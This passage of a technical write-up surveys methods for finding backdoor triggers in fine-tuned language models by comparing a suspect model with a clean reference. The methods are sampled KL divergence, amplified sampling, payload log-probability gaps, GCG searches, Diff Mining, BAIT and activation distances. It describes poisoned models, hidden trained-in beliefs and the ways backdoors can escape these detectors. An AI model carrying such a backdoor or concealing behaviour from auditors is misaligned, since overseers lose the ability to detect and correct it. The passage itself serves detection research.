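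The auditor can also draw more samples for fewer candidates as the search narrows. For example, they could score 256 candidates on two continuations each, the best 64 on eight, the best 16 on 32 and the best four on 128. This takes 2,048 continuations, half as many as giving all 256 candidates 16 each, and the standard deviation of the finalists' scores falls to about 0.18 nats. But the early rounds can eliminate triggers with rare payloads. If a payload appears in 5% of continuations, two samples miss it 90% of the time, so its trigger would probably not survive the first round.

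### Which distribution to sample from

The chain rule requires openings sampled from B. Sampling them from R averages the same next-token divergences over text the clean model would write, which is a different objective. In the example the score stays at 7.96, because both models write "The answer is". With a longer payload, R would rarely write the payload's first word, so the sum would include the divergence at that word but little from the rest of the payload. That may be enough to find a trigger. Sampling from R fails when B reaches the payload through an opening that R rarely produces.

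A more aggressive option is to sample from an exaggerated version of B. Reichherzer and colleagues use this technique, called logit-diff amplification, to study failures that fine-tuning has made rare. For a trigger search, each token would come from

Q(t) ∝ B(t) × ( B(t) / R(t) )^α,

where α = 0 gives B, α = −1 gives R, and positive values move further in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model. Suppose that B takes the opening that leads to the payload 5% of the time and R takes it 1% of the time. With α = 1 the share rises to 22%, and with α = 2 to 59%. The chance that 16 continuations all miss falls from 44% to 2% and then to practically zero. Amplification does nothing, however, if both models take the opening 5% of the time, because B/R is then 1 and there is no difference to exaggerate.

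To recover the average under B, the auditor multiplies each continuation's contribution by an importance weight, its probability under B divided by its probability under Q. With α = 1, a continuation that reaches the payload gets a weight of 0.23. The payload's contribution still averages 0.40, but its standard deviation over 16 samples falls from 0.43 to 0.19. Re and colleagues restate the classical result that the best distribution to sample from picks each continuation with a probability proportional to its probability under the model times the size of its score. If the score is never negative, sampling from this distribution gives an estimate with zero variance. Nobody can build it without already knowing the average being estimated, but amplification moves toward it.

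A search may work better without the importance weights. They restore the true score of 0.40, which is below the decoy's 0.83. Without them, the payload contributes 1.71 nats at α = 1 and 4.69 at α = 2, while the decoy stays at 0.83 because its difference is at the first token, before any sampling. However, amplification also exaggerates harmless habits that come later in the answer, and a large α may make the text incoherent.

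Weighted estimates can also be badly wrong. Reichherzer and colleagues used them to estimate how often versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code still wrote insecure code. The estimates worked well on single expressions, where each failure takes one form. On whole functions, where a failure can take several forms, one estimate was more than 70 times too low because the amplified model had not produced the form of failure seen in the real model. Another was 11 times too high. In a separate test with stronger amplification, an estimate was 283 times too low after a single important sequence dropped out of the sample. Their preferred method, which extrapolates from the amplified failure rate instead of reweighting, came within a factor of three of direct measurements on 37 of 41 targets.

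The weights become less reliable as continuations get longer, because each weight is a product over the continuation's tokens. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, then over 64 tokens the weights would be so uneven that 1,000 continuations would give an estimate only about as precise as three unweighted ones.

The same experiments give some evidence that summed divergence tracks behaviour. Reichherzer and colleagues amplified six fine-tunes of one base model to different degrees and plotted the failure rate on one prompt against the summed divergence from the base model. The six curves roughly coincided over four orders of magnitude of failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that the relation may weaken in longer answers, where K₁ and K₀, the differences unrelated to how often the failure occurs, can grow larger.

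### Gradients

Sampling interrupts the gradient calculation behind GCG's shortlist, because a sampled token is a discrete choice. A small change in the input alters each token's probability but not the token already drawn.

A change in the input affects the summed divergence by changing both how much the models differ along a given continuation and how likely that continuation is. Differentiating the KL along sampled text captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes this error in language model training, where losses computed token by token give at best part of the gradient. In the rare-branch example, a swap that raised the share of "The answer is" openings from 5% to 10% would double the score to 0.80, but the partial gradient would not include that gain.

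Differentiating sampled log-ratios is worse because the gradient carries no information about how the input affects B. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) shows that this gradient is zero on average when only the sampling model changes, as in training. In a trigger search the input goes to both models, so B's part averages to zero and R's part remains. The search would then favour inputs that make B's text unlikely under R.

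The simplest workaround is to fix the continuation. The auditor has R answer the prompt without the candidate string, then feeds that answer to both models by teacher forcing and sums the exact KL over its positions. This objective has no sampling noise, and its gradient is complete. In the example, R answers "The answer is Lima", and the trigger scores the full 7.96 at the fourth token. The whale backdoor should show up too, since B should become more likely to mention whales after the first sentence of an ordinary answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a related loss in their scanner, normalised by length and computed on the suspect model's own untriggered answers.

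The weakness of a fixed continuation is that it does not change with the candidate. If the trigger makes B open in an unusual way and the payload depends on that opening, the fixed text never provides the context the payload needs. The auditor can reduce this bias by using several continuations and occasionally replacing them with new ones sampled with the current best string in the prompt.

Score-function gradients remove the bias but have high variance. They multiply the gradient of a continuation's log-probability by the continuation's score, so an input gets credit for making high-scoring text more likely. *On a few pitfalls* reduces the variance by crediting each token only with the log-ratios from its own position onwards, since the earlier ones contribute nothing on average. It reports that further improvement is difficult. Amini and colleagues derive a version with exact KL at each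 position and used it to train the film-review model. Over five runs with each estimator, training was steadier with exact KL. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, and the exact-KL models produced 76% of the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. Re and colleagues found that exact sums cut the variance of such gradients by up to 89%.

Those results concern a model's weights. None of these papers tried the method on input tokens, where the task looks harder. For a four-token string and SmolLM2's vocabulary, GCG needs 196,608 slopes, which is a lot to estimate from 16 continuations. Reichherzer and colleagues use score functions to estimate a single slope, the rate at which failures become more common with α, and their running example had 124 failures to average over.

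A soft rollout feeds the model the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token at each step. This makes the whole calculation smooth and free of sampling noise. But the models were not trained on blended tokens. If B gives "Lima" and "Quito" equal probability, the next step starts from a mixture of the two, which doesn't correspond to any answer B would write. The error is small where the models put most of the probability on one token, but it can build up over a long continuation.

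GCG can work with a fairly inaccurate gradient because it uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate token swaps. A biased gradient with little noise, such as one computed on a fixed continuation, may therefore work better than an unbiased but noisy one. The auditor can build the shortlist using fixed continuations, then score the candidates on sampled ones.

### The cost of scoring whole continuations

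Scoring a 50-token candidate prompt with 16 continuations of 64 tokens requires processing 2 × (50 + 16 × 64) = 2,148 tokens across the two models, if the software processes the prompt once per model and reuses the result.

| What the auditor scores | Tokens per candidate | Relative to next-token KL |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 100 | 1 |
| One continuation of 64 tokens, fixed or sampled | 228 | 2.3 |
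| 16 continuations of 16 tokens | 612 | 6.1 |
| 16 continuations of 64 tokens | 2,148 | 21 |
| 128 continuations of 64 tokens | 16,484 | 165 |

A full GCG run of 76,800 candidates with 16 long continuations each takes 165 million tokens for one test question, compared with 7.7 million for next-token KL. The difference in running time is probably larger, because B has to generate its continuations, and generating tokens is slower than scoring them. R only scores the continuations, unless the auditor uses amplified sampling, which runs both models at every step. Fixed continuations are the fastest because neither model generates text during the search.

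A search can save compute by screening candidates with a faster objective and sampling continuations only for the best. Next-token KL is the wrong screen for delayed payloads because it would discard the trigger before any continuations were sampled. Measuring divergence over a fixed continuation takes little more compute and would keep the trigger, at least when the payload interrupts ordinary text.

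### How much of the answer to score

The window is the number of answer tokens that the auditor scores. It has to include the start of the payload but not the end. Once B has written the first few words of a payload, R can often predict the rest from context, so the later words add less to the divergence. A window of 16 tokens is ample for the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor but could easily miss the payload about whales.

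Long windows include harmless differences between B and R as well as the payload. Suppose the two models differ by 0.05 nats at every ordinary position. That adds 3.2 nats over 64 tokens and 8.0 over 160, as much as the payload. Because this total depends on the length of the answer, it varies between candidates. A string that makes B write 64 tokens instead of four gains 3.0 nats from length alone, so a search may favour inputs that produce long answers. The problem is worse if R is an untouched base model. At the median of about 1.1 nats per token between fine-tuned models and their base models, 64 tokens add 70 nats, and an 8-nat payload would be hard to notice.

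Dividing the score by the length of the answer removes the bias towards long answers but introduces one towards short answers. A payload worth 7.96 nats in a 64-token answer averages 0.12 per token, while the decoy's 0.83 nats in a two-token answer average 0.42, so the decoy again ranks higher. Dividing every score by the same window length doesn't change the ranking. The auditor could instead subtract the divergence that a harmless fine-tune shows at the same positions, or rank candidates by their largest divergence at a single position, where a payload of 7.96 nats outranks differences of 0.05, however many there are.

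Discounting multiplies the divergence at position n by γ^(n−1), for some γ below 1, so later tokens count less. This has some justification, since longer openings vary more and the later terms are noisier, but it gradually brings back myopia. With γ = 0.9, a payload at the fourth token keeps 5.81 of its 7.96 nats, and one at the 23rd token or later scores below the decoy. With γ = 0.98, a payload keeps more than half its value up to the 35th token.

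When the auditor already suspects a late payload, it may make more sense to leave out the first few tokens. Harmless differences tend to be largest there, and in the example the decoy's score falls to zero if the window starts at the second token. The auditor can run next-token KL separately to cover payloads that begin at the first token.

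## Log-probability gaps on a suspected payload: looking ahead by guessing the ending

Sampling is slow because the auditor has to wait for B to write the payload. An auditor who can guess the payload's wording can instead give that text to both models and compute how likely each is to write it.

For a prompt x and a chosen text y, the payload gap is

G(x, y) = ln B(y | x) − ln R(y | x) = Σ ln( B(y_n | x, y_<n) / R(y_n | x, y_<n) ).

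A gap of 2.3 nats means B is ten times as likely as R to write y after x. Summed divergence averages this log-ratio over sampled answers, whereas the payload gap computes it for a single answer, or part of one, that the auditor has chosen.

### Scoring a whole payload in one pass

Since the auditor supplies y, each model processes the prompt and payload together by teacher forcing and gives the probability of every payload token in one pass. With a 50-token prompt and a ten-token payload, the two models process 120 tokens per candidate, compared with 100 for next-token KL and 2,148 for 16 sampled continuations of 64 tokens each. The auditor also needs only one probability per payload token from each model, not the full distribution.

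Because the payload is a fixed text, the score has no sampling noise and its gradient is complete. The gradient also remains useful on prompts where B and R agree and next-token KL is flat. The payload gap is zero there too, but its gradient can be nonzero, because a small change to the prompt may raise the payload's probability under B and not under R.

GCG was designed for fixed target texts. Hughes and colleagues used it to search for a five-token suffix that made the suspect model likely to begin its output with "Sure, here is". The payload gap adds the clean reference model to this objective.

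### Why a late payload needs its lead-in

Suppose the auditor in the invented example guesses that the payload is the wrong city and scores it after "The answer is". Its probability is 0.90 under B and 0.0001 under R, so the gap is ln(0.90/0.0001) = 9.1 nats. The decoy again scores 0 after this lead-in.

Now suppose the auditor scores the city straight after the prompt. The original example gives the city zero probability as a first word, but real models give every token at least a little. If B gives it 0.001 there and R gives it 0.0001, the gap is 2.3 nats. That is still larger than the decoy's gap, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because fine-tuning on questions about capitals could easily make any city name ten times as likely as a first word.

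The auditor can also include the lead-in in the payload and score "The answer is" plus the city, starting from the end of the prompt. In the example this again gives 9.1 nats, because both models assign the lead-in the same probability. If those probabilities differed, the score would include the difference, whether or not it was harmless.

When the lead-in is unknown, the auditor can sample several openings and score the payload after each. Averaging each model's probabilities and then taking the log-ratio better matches what the auditor wants to know, which is how likely each model is to reach the payload by any of these openings, than averaging the gaps does. Suppose that only one opening in ten leads to the payload. After that opening, B gives the payload a probability of 0.9 and R gives it 0.0001. After the other nine, both give it one in a million. The average of the ten gaps is 0.91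 nats, barely above the 0.83 that the decoy scores on KL. The log-ratio of the averaged probabilities is 9.0 nats.

With ten openings of ten tokens each, testing a ten-token payload takes 500 tokens per candidate. If the payload is a single distinctive word, the auditor can reduce this to 228 by having each model read an ordinary 64-token answer once. That pass gives the model's next-token distribution, and so the word's probability, at every position. This method might suit the whale backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues, though "whale" may become likely only after a few transitional words that an ordinary answer doesn't contain.

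### Large gaps on text that neither model would write

A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. If B gives the payload a probability of 10^−8 and R gives it 10^−14, the gap is 13.8 nats, which is larger than the gap for the real trigger. Yet B would write the payload only about once in a hundred million answers.

Multiplying the gap by B's probability for the payload corrects this. The product is the payload's term in the KL divergence, so text that is improbable under B contributes almost nothing. The table compares this product with the plain gap on four invented prompts. The last column adds 0.0001 to both probabilities before taking the ratio.

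| Prompt | Payload under B | Payload under R | Gap | Gap × B's probability | Gap with a floor of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9.10 | 8.19 | 8.41 |
| Part of the trigger | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0.002 | 1.70 |
| Odd string | 10^−8 | 10^−14 | 13.82 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Order to name the wrong city | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Weighting ranks the full trigger first, but it nearly erases the partial trigger's score, which falls below that of the plain instruction to name the wrong city. A token-by-token search needs credit for partial triggers to get started. The floor keeps that credit and still removes the odd string. However, the score doesn't reflect progress below the floor, so an auditor might start with a very low floor and raise it as the payload becomes more likely.

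Another option is to subtract only half of R's log-probability, the weight that *Backdoor in the Loop* gives its clean model. The full trigger then scores 4.5, but the partial trigger and the odd string both score −2.3, so this version can't distinguish a promising string from a useless one.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) covers models that choose from a fixed list of responses. It rates a candidate by the probability of the payload response minus the probability of the correct one, both under the suspect model, using probabilities rather than their logarithms. Text the model almost never writes can't score well on this measure. However, a rise in the payload's probability from 10^−8 to 10^−4 barely changes the difference but adds 9.2 nats to the log-probability. The logarithm therefore gives much more guidance early in a search, when every candidate is far from the trigger.

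### Long payloads hide an unlikely beginning

Searches often divide the loss on a target text (its negative log-probability) by the number of tokens. Suppose B gives the first token of a 100-token payload probability 0.001, and each of the other 99 probability 0.99 given the text before it. The total loss is 6.9 + 1.0 = 7.9 nats, and the average is 0.08 nats per token. B starts the payload in only one answer in a thousand, but the low average makes the payload look nearly certain.

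Using the total doesn't fully solve the problem. A search can gain 0.5 nats by raising the probability of each of the other 99 tokens from 0.99 to 0.995, which is as much as it would gain by making the first token 65% more likely. Raising the probabilities of the later tokens doesn't help an auditor, because B already completes the payload reliably once it has begun.

There is good evidence that real backdoors look like this. Shen, Cheng and colleagues show in *BAIT* that training on a fixed payload teaches a model to predict each part of the payload from the parts before it, as well as to link the trigger to the payload. They poisoned Llama-2-7B to say "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When they appended "We have" to 20 harmless prompts without the trigger, the model gave "kidnapped" an average probability of 0.99.

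Suppose the backdoored model B gives each of the last nine tokens of a ten-token payload a probability of 0.99, with or without the trigger, and the reference R gives each of them 0.1. Those nine tokens add 20.6 nats to every candidate's payload gap. If the addition is the same for every candidate, it doesn't change the ranking, but it makes them all look suspicious. Small variations in it can also hide differences in how likely B is to start the payload. For example, a string that halves R's probabilities for the nine tokens gains 6.2 nats without making B any more likely to start the payload.

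The simplest remedy is to score only the first one or two tokens of the payload, after a suitable lead-in. A search can also focus on the least likely token by replacing the average with a smooth maximum such as mellowmax. In either case, the auditor should check the first payload token separately before trusting a high score.

### What subtracting the reference removes

Some texts are easy to get out of any model. In the extreme case in the table's last row, the prompt orders the model to name the wrong city, and both models do. A search that maximised only B's probability would rank this prompt above the real trigger, at 0.95 against 0.90. Subtracting R's log-probability reduces the prompt's score to 0.05 nats. The same subtraction should remove many of the generic jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found when they ran GCG with the target "Sure, here is" and no reference model.

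A backdoor that changes the length of answers illustrates the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, fine-tuned four models to summarise documents. They poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a brief summary, so that phrases such as "Tell me seriously" produced a long one. On legal cases the triggers made summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, while "Tell me seriously" changed the length by less than 7% in clean models.

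They then searched for triggers by maximising the length of the suspect model's answers. For one poisoned model, the top-ranked words included "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", and "seriously" came 150th. Words like "extensively" lengthen a clean model's answers too, so the search flagged 70% to 100% of clean models as poisoned.

Li and colleagues had no reference model, so they added a penalty for words that push the suspect's internal state in the direction from "Tersely" to "Verbosely". "Seriously" rose to 7th place, and false alarms fell to between 0 and 3 in 10. An auditor with a clean reference could probably get much of the same benefit by subtracting the length of R's answer, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

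Subtraction can also remove part of a real payload. In another version of the attack, the trigger was the word "Briefly" in place of "Tersely". The poisoned model wrote long summaries for many synonyms of "briefly", but clean models also wrote noticeably longer summaries for such synonyms than for "Tersely", so subtracting R would leave only the poisoned model's extra length.

Subtracting R's log-probability does not remove every false positive. If B's training data contained a slogan or standard disclaimer that R never saw, the gap on that text will be large even without a backdoor. An ordinary jailbreak that works on B but not on R will also produce a large gap.

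### Payloads without a fixed text

The payload of Khilar's capital-city models is to agree with the user, so the wording changes with every question, but a template is enough. For each test question, the auditor inserts the user's wrong suggestion after "The answer is", then averages the gap over questions. This works because the answers follow one format, whereas agreement in open conversation could take thousands of forms.

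A payload with a definite message may still vary in wording. If it is ten words long and B chooses each word from two equally likely options, each version has a probability of about 0.001, even if B delivers the message every time. Weighting by the probability of a single version would then give a reliable backdoor a low score. The auditor can instead list several versions, add up their probabilities under each model and take the log-ratio of the sums. The list has to include a version B is reasonably likely to write.

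When a list is hopeless, a classifier can decide which answers count. Let H be the set of answers that the classifier flags. Reichherzer and colleagues define the rate of a failure in this way, as the total probability of all the answers in H. A payload gap for behaviour is then

ln P_B(H | x) − ln P_R(H | x),

where P_B and P_R are the shares of each model's answers that fall in H. Hughes and colleagues used such classifiers to measure attack success, including a language model that judged whether an answer was strongly negative.

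This requires sampling again. In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, a model completes a function that compares two secret tokens, and a parser flags any completion that uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak the secret. Two thousand completions from a model typically contained none that were flagged. Measuring how often the base model and its fine-tuned version produced flagged completions took a few hundred thousand completions in total.

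An auditor doesn't need such precision about R. If the classifier flags none of 100 answers from R, R's rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If it flags 90% of B's answers, the gap is at least 3.4 nats, which is enough to justify reading the answers. But 100 answers of 64 tokens from each model take 12,900 tokens, so this test is better suited to a few final candidates than to every candidate in a search.

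A classifier's verdict has no gradient with respect to the input, but the auditor can differentiate the log-probabilities of failing answers instead. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the slope of the log failure rate equals the average slope of these log-probabilities when the model generates the answers itself. They use the result to vary the strength of amplification, and the same algebra holds for small changes to a prompt. The auditor can therefore sample from B, keep the answers that the classifier flags and use them as fixed payloads. This method requires at least one flagged answer in the sample, because otherwise the auditor has no log-probabilities to differentiate.

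Some behaviours can be measured by proxy. To look for a length backdoor, for example, the auditor could give both models a complete short summary and compare how likely each is to continue instead of ending the answer. This comparison takes one forward pass per model and has a gradient, whereas measuring length directly requires both models to write their full answers.

### Finding the payload before the trigger

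There are too many possible payloads to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^31 texts of seven tokens. Searching for the trigger and the payload together doesn't work well either. When Shen and colleagues tried this on a poisoned Llama-2-7B, using GCG and three other methods, the loss had settled near 4.5 after 1,000 updates. The true trigger and payload would have given a loss of 0.1.

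Comparing the models on ordinary text can suggest where to look. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, subtract the original model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's logit.
3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
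4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

The whole procedure takes 60,000 tokens across the two models, as many as scoring 600 candidates with next-token KL. In the reported tests, results were good across a broad range of settings but got worse with very few contexts or very short lists.

One test model was a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on documents with invented facts about baking cakes. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the original model's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. An increase of that size multiplies a token's odds by about 19 relative to a token whose logit is unchanged. "Applied", a less relevant word, had a higher logit in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average.

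Kocher and colleagues also mixed the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary training text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant words than another method based on hidden activations, and a GPT-5 agent given Diff Mining's word list scored higher at identifying what the model had learned.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers reward models score highly during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. One run of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of them. Two of the beliefs were that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code and that they favour recipes containing chocolate. "Kotlin" made the list in 14.9% of contexts and "chocolate" in 12.5%.

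The choice of text affects what the method finds. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. An auditor who suspects a particular subject can therefore use text on that subject.

The method outputs a list of words, and inferring the payload from it takes some guesswork. For a model trained never to say the secret word "smile", the list included "selfies" and "photographers". For a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, it included "Hmm" and "Maybe", which reflect a harmless style. A variant sorts the words into topics, and it separated cake baking from programming in a model trained on both. This could help when B has learned a harmless subject along with the payload.

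Kocher and colleagues did not test the method on payloads that require a secret trigger, and such a payload might barely affect ordinary text. Shen and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their scanner, BAIT, recovers payloads without knowing the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 harmless prompts as a possible start of the payload. It then extends the text with the token that has the highest average probability across the prompts. BAIT reports a backdoor if the resulting text has an average probability per token above 0.9.

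In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct "have". Following "are" produced the wrong sentence, "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37. To avoid such errors, BAIT looks one token further when the next token is uncertain. "Have" leads to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, whereas the best continuation of "are" has probability 0.17, so BAIT selects "have".

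On 122 open models, BAIT gave a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one about 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for five methods that searched for the trigger and payload together. A scan took 13 minutes on average, and about 40 minutes for a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. BAIT needs no reference model, but an auditor who has one could discount stock phrases that the reference completes just as confidently.

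The method depends on the payload having fairly stable wording. Shen and colleagues also trained a model on 20 paraphrases of "Michael! He is the best!". With 20% of the training data poisoned, BAIT still recovered a sentence with the right meaning and a score of 0.94. With 10% poisoned, the score fell to 0.53 and BAIT missed the backdoor, though the trigger itself worked on only about half of the prompts. A payload such as agreeing with the user has no common sentence for BAIT to recover.

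### The cost of a wrong guess

A full GCG run of 76,800 candidates at 120 tokens each takes 9.2 million tokens for one test question. If the guessed payload is wrong, the search will still return its best string, but that string only makes B more likely than R to write something irrelevant. A low score means only that the search found no input that makes B much more likely than R to write the guessed text. The backdoor may have another payload.

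A guess that is nearly right can mislead the search more than one that is completely wrong. Suppose the real payload contains "kidnapped" and the auditor writes "abducted". With the trigger present, B puts almost all its probability on "kidnapped", leaving little for other words. If B gives "abducted" 0.0001 and R gives it 0.001, the word lowers the gap by 2.3 nats, so the search moves away from the trigger. Scoring several wordings together reduces this risk.

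Testing many guesses takes relatively little compute, because the models need to read the prompt only once. Twenty payloads of ten tokens each take 500 tokens per candidate, less than a quarter of what 16 long continuations need. Even if each payload had its own search, an auditor could try about 18 payloads with the compute needed for one search using summed divergence. Guessing is worthwhile when earlier tests have produced a short list of payloads, but summed divergence is safer when the auditor has no idea what the payload might be.

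## Distance between hidden activations: detecting a difference before it is spoken

An auditor who can't guess the payload and lacks the compute to sample continuations can still compare the models' hidden activations as they process the prompt. If the trigger changes B's activations, the difference may be measurable before either model generates a token.

### Activations and three distances

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. After the last layer, an output matrix turns each vector into logits. The backdoored model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A hidden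 activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Attention never uses later positions, so only the last prompt position has access to the whole prompt.

Let h_B and h_R be the two models' activations at the same layer and position on the same prompt, and let δ = h_B − h_R. Giving both models the same prompt means that any difference comes from the changed weights, as Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. The auditor can turn δ into a single number in three ways:

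Euclidean distance = ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ

cosine distance = 1 − (h_B · h_R) / (‖h_B‖ ‖h_R‖)

scaled distance = √( (δ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (δ − μ) )

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors. If h_R is (3, 4) and h_B is (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 but the cosine distance is 0. If h_B is instead (4, 3), the Euclidean distance is 1.41 and the cosine distance is 0.04. Ignoring length is often reasonable because many models rescale each vector before processing it further.

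Scaled (Mahalanobis) distance uses the mean μ and covariance matrix C of δ on ordinary prompts. If the components of δ vary independently, it divides each component's deviation from μ by that component's standard deviation on those prompts.

The closest published use of this objective is by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They add up the Euclidean or cosine distances over all layers at the last prompt token, then measure how many standard deviations the total is above the average for harmless prompts. Cosine distance made prompts that set off the hidden behaviour stand out more in 11 of their 12 suspect models. But Euclidean distance was better at ranking related prompts above unrelated ones in seven, so neither is clearly preferable.

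### Why the models must share coordinates

Subtracting one activation from another makes sense only if each entry means the same thing in both models. A shared architecture guarantees only that the vectors have the same length. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that any invertible linear change to a hidden layer's coordinates leaves the output unchanged if later weights compensate. For example, swapping the first two entries of every vector in B, and reordering the weights to match, would not change B's output. If R and B both had (3, 0) before the swap, B would now have (0, 3), and the Euclidean distance between them would rise from 0 to 4.24 although both models behave as they did before.

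If B started as a copy of R, they began with the same coordinates for their hidden activations, and light fine-tuning probably preserves them. Two models trained separately from scratch have no such shared starting point.

Haselhorst and colleagues create a suitable reference by fine-tuning a public model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference picks up the suspect's harmless changes as well as its coordinates. It should not pick up the backdoor, because the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The extra training takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run and is needed only once per suspect. The method fails if the hidden behaviour also occurs on prompts that are common in the training set, since the reference then learns that behaviour too.

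### How a late payload can show up in the prompt

In the invented example, the models' outputs first differ at the fourth answer token. To predict that token, each model processes "The answer is" and uses attention to read the vectors at the prompt positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain that a position's internal computation reaches later positions only through attention. If B marks the prompt as triggered, the mark must therefore be in vectors computed before the answer begins. One pass over the prompt can reveal it, even though next-token KL is zero.

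Training can produce such a mark because, during fine-tuning, an error at the fourth answer token sends a gradient back through attention to the computations at the prompt positions. Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a model computes something that is useless for the next token but helps with later ones. Their alternative, breadcrumbs, is that features useful for the next token also happen to help later. A mark that doesn't affect the first answer token has to be pre-caching.

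It is uncertain how much ordinary models pre-cache. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in GPT-2 and more in the larger Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting future tokens than features that served the next token directly. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the prompt's activations held information mainly about the next few tokens when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but that this information extended much further ahead when models had to find a path through a graph.

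Kulumba and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a backdoored model that switches from English to French in response to a nine-token Latin trigger. Attention gathered information about the trigger into the last prompt position at layers 3 to 7. Corrupting the vector at that position, in any layer, almost completely prevented the switch. Yet classifiers trained to detect French in the activations labelled them English through much of the network, so an auditor looking for signs of the payload would have missed the signal. An auditor who measures distance over the whole vector doesn't need to know what to look for.

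The French payload begins immediately, so this experiment shows where the model recognises a trigger, but not whether it does so at the same point when the payload is delayed. Haselhorst and colleagues report that suspects whose hidden behaviour begins several tokens into the answer still scored high at the last prompt token. They don't know whether this holds for behaviour that begins much later.

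### When the prompt activations match

A backdoor can also leave activations at the prompt positions unchanged. Suppose fine-tuning adds a mechanism to B that switches on only at the word "is" in "The answer is". It then checks whether "Quartz ledger:" appeared earlier and, if so, copies the city that the user suggested. The prompt doesn't contain "The answer is", so the mechanism stays off while B processes it. B and R therefore have identical activations at every layer and prompt position. The squared distance and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient can't guide GCG's choice of tokens.

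This backdoor needs no special mark because the prompt's vectors already encode the trigger words in both R and B. Picozzi cites a proof that, under mild conditions, a transformer's hidden states almost surely identify the prompt. B differs from R in how it later uses this information.

Many models seem to wait in this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets, in which the end of the first line determines a word about eight tokens into the second line. They replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions then followed the new rhyme, so the model was using information stored at the line break. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion. These models instead kept referring back to the first line's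 rhyme word while generating the second line. A backdoored model could refer back to its trigger phrase in the same way.

In the largest Qwen and Llama models, simple classifiers could still predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. An activation can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

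Fine-tuning usually changes many weights, so the two models' hidden activations are unlikely to match exactly. The more realistic risk is that the backdoor leaves only a small difference, which harmless changes obscure.

Measuring activations along the answer solves the problem. If the auditor appends "The answer is" to the prompt, the mechanism switches on at "is" and the activations differ there. This takes 106 tokens per candidate. If the opening is unknown, the auditor can run both models on a 64-token answer from R, which uses 228 tokens, or on 16 continuations sampled from B, which uses 2,148. Sampling makes the score noisy again. Activations may allow a slightly shorter window than KL, since they can differ a few tokens before the payload begins.

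### Differences that don't affect the output

Activation distance can also be large when the output barely changes. For a small change δ in an activation, Picozzi gives the approximation

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ,

where the matrix G combines the effect of the later layers with the sensitivity of the next-token distribution. A movement along a direction that G maps to zero has almost no effect on the next token, however much it adds to the Euclidean distance. Conversely, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes, two activations that are close together can lead to very different predictions.

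Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Geometry* that plain distance can be a poor guide to changes in output. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, made 50 one-token changes to each and ran them through Qwen3-0.6B. The Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Weighting the distance by each direction's effect on the output raised the correlation to 0.84. The experiment compared input embeddings within one model, so the exact figures may not apply to the hidden layers of two models.

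The match is poor partly because the input has far more dimensions than the vector that determines the next token. Qwen3-0.6B represents a ten-token message with 10,240 numbers, but its next-token distribution depends on a final vector of only 1,024. At least 9,216 independent directions in the input therefore have no first-order effect on that distribution.

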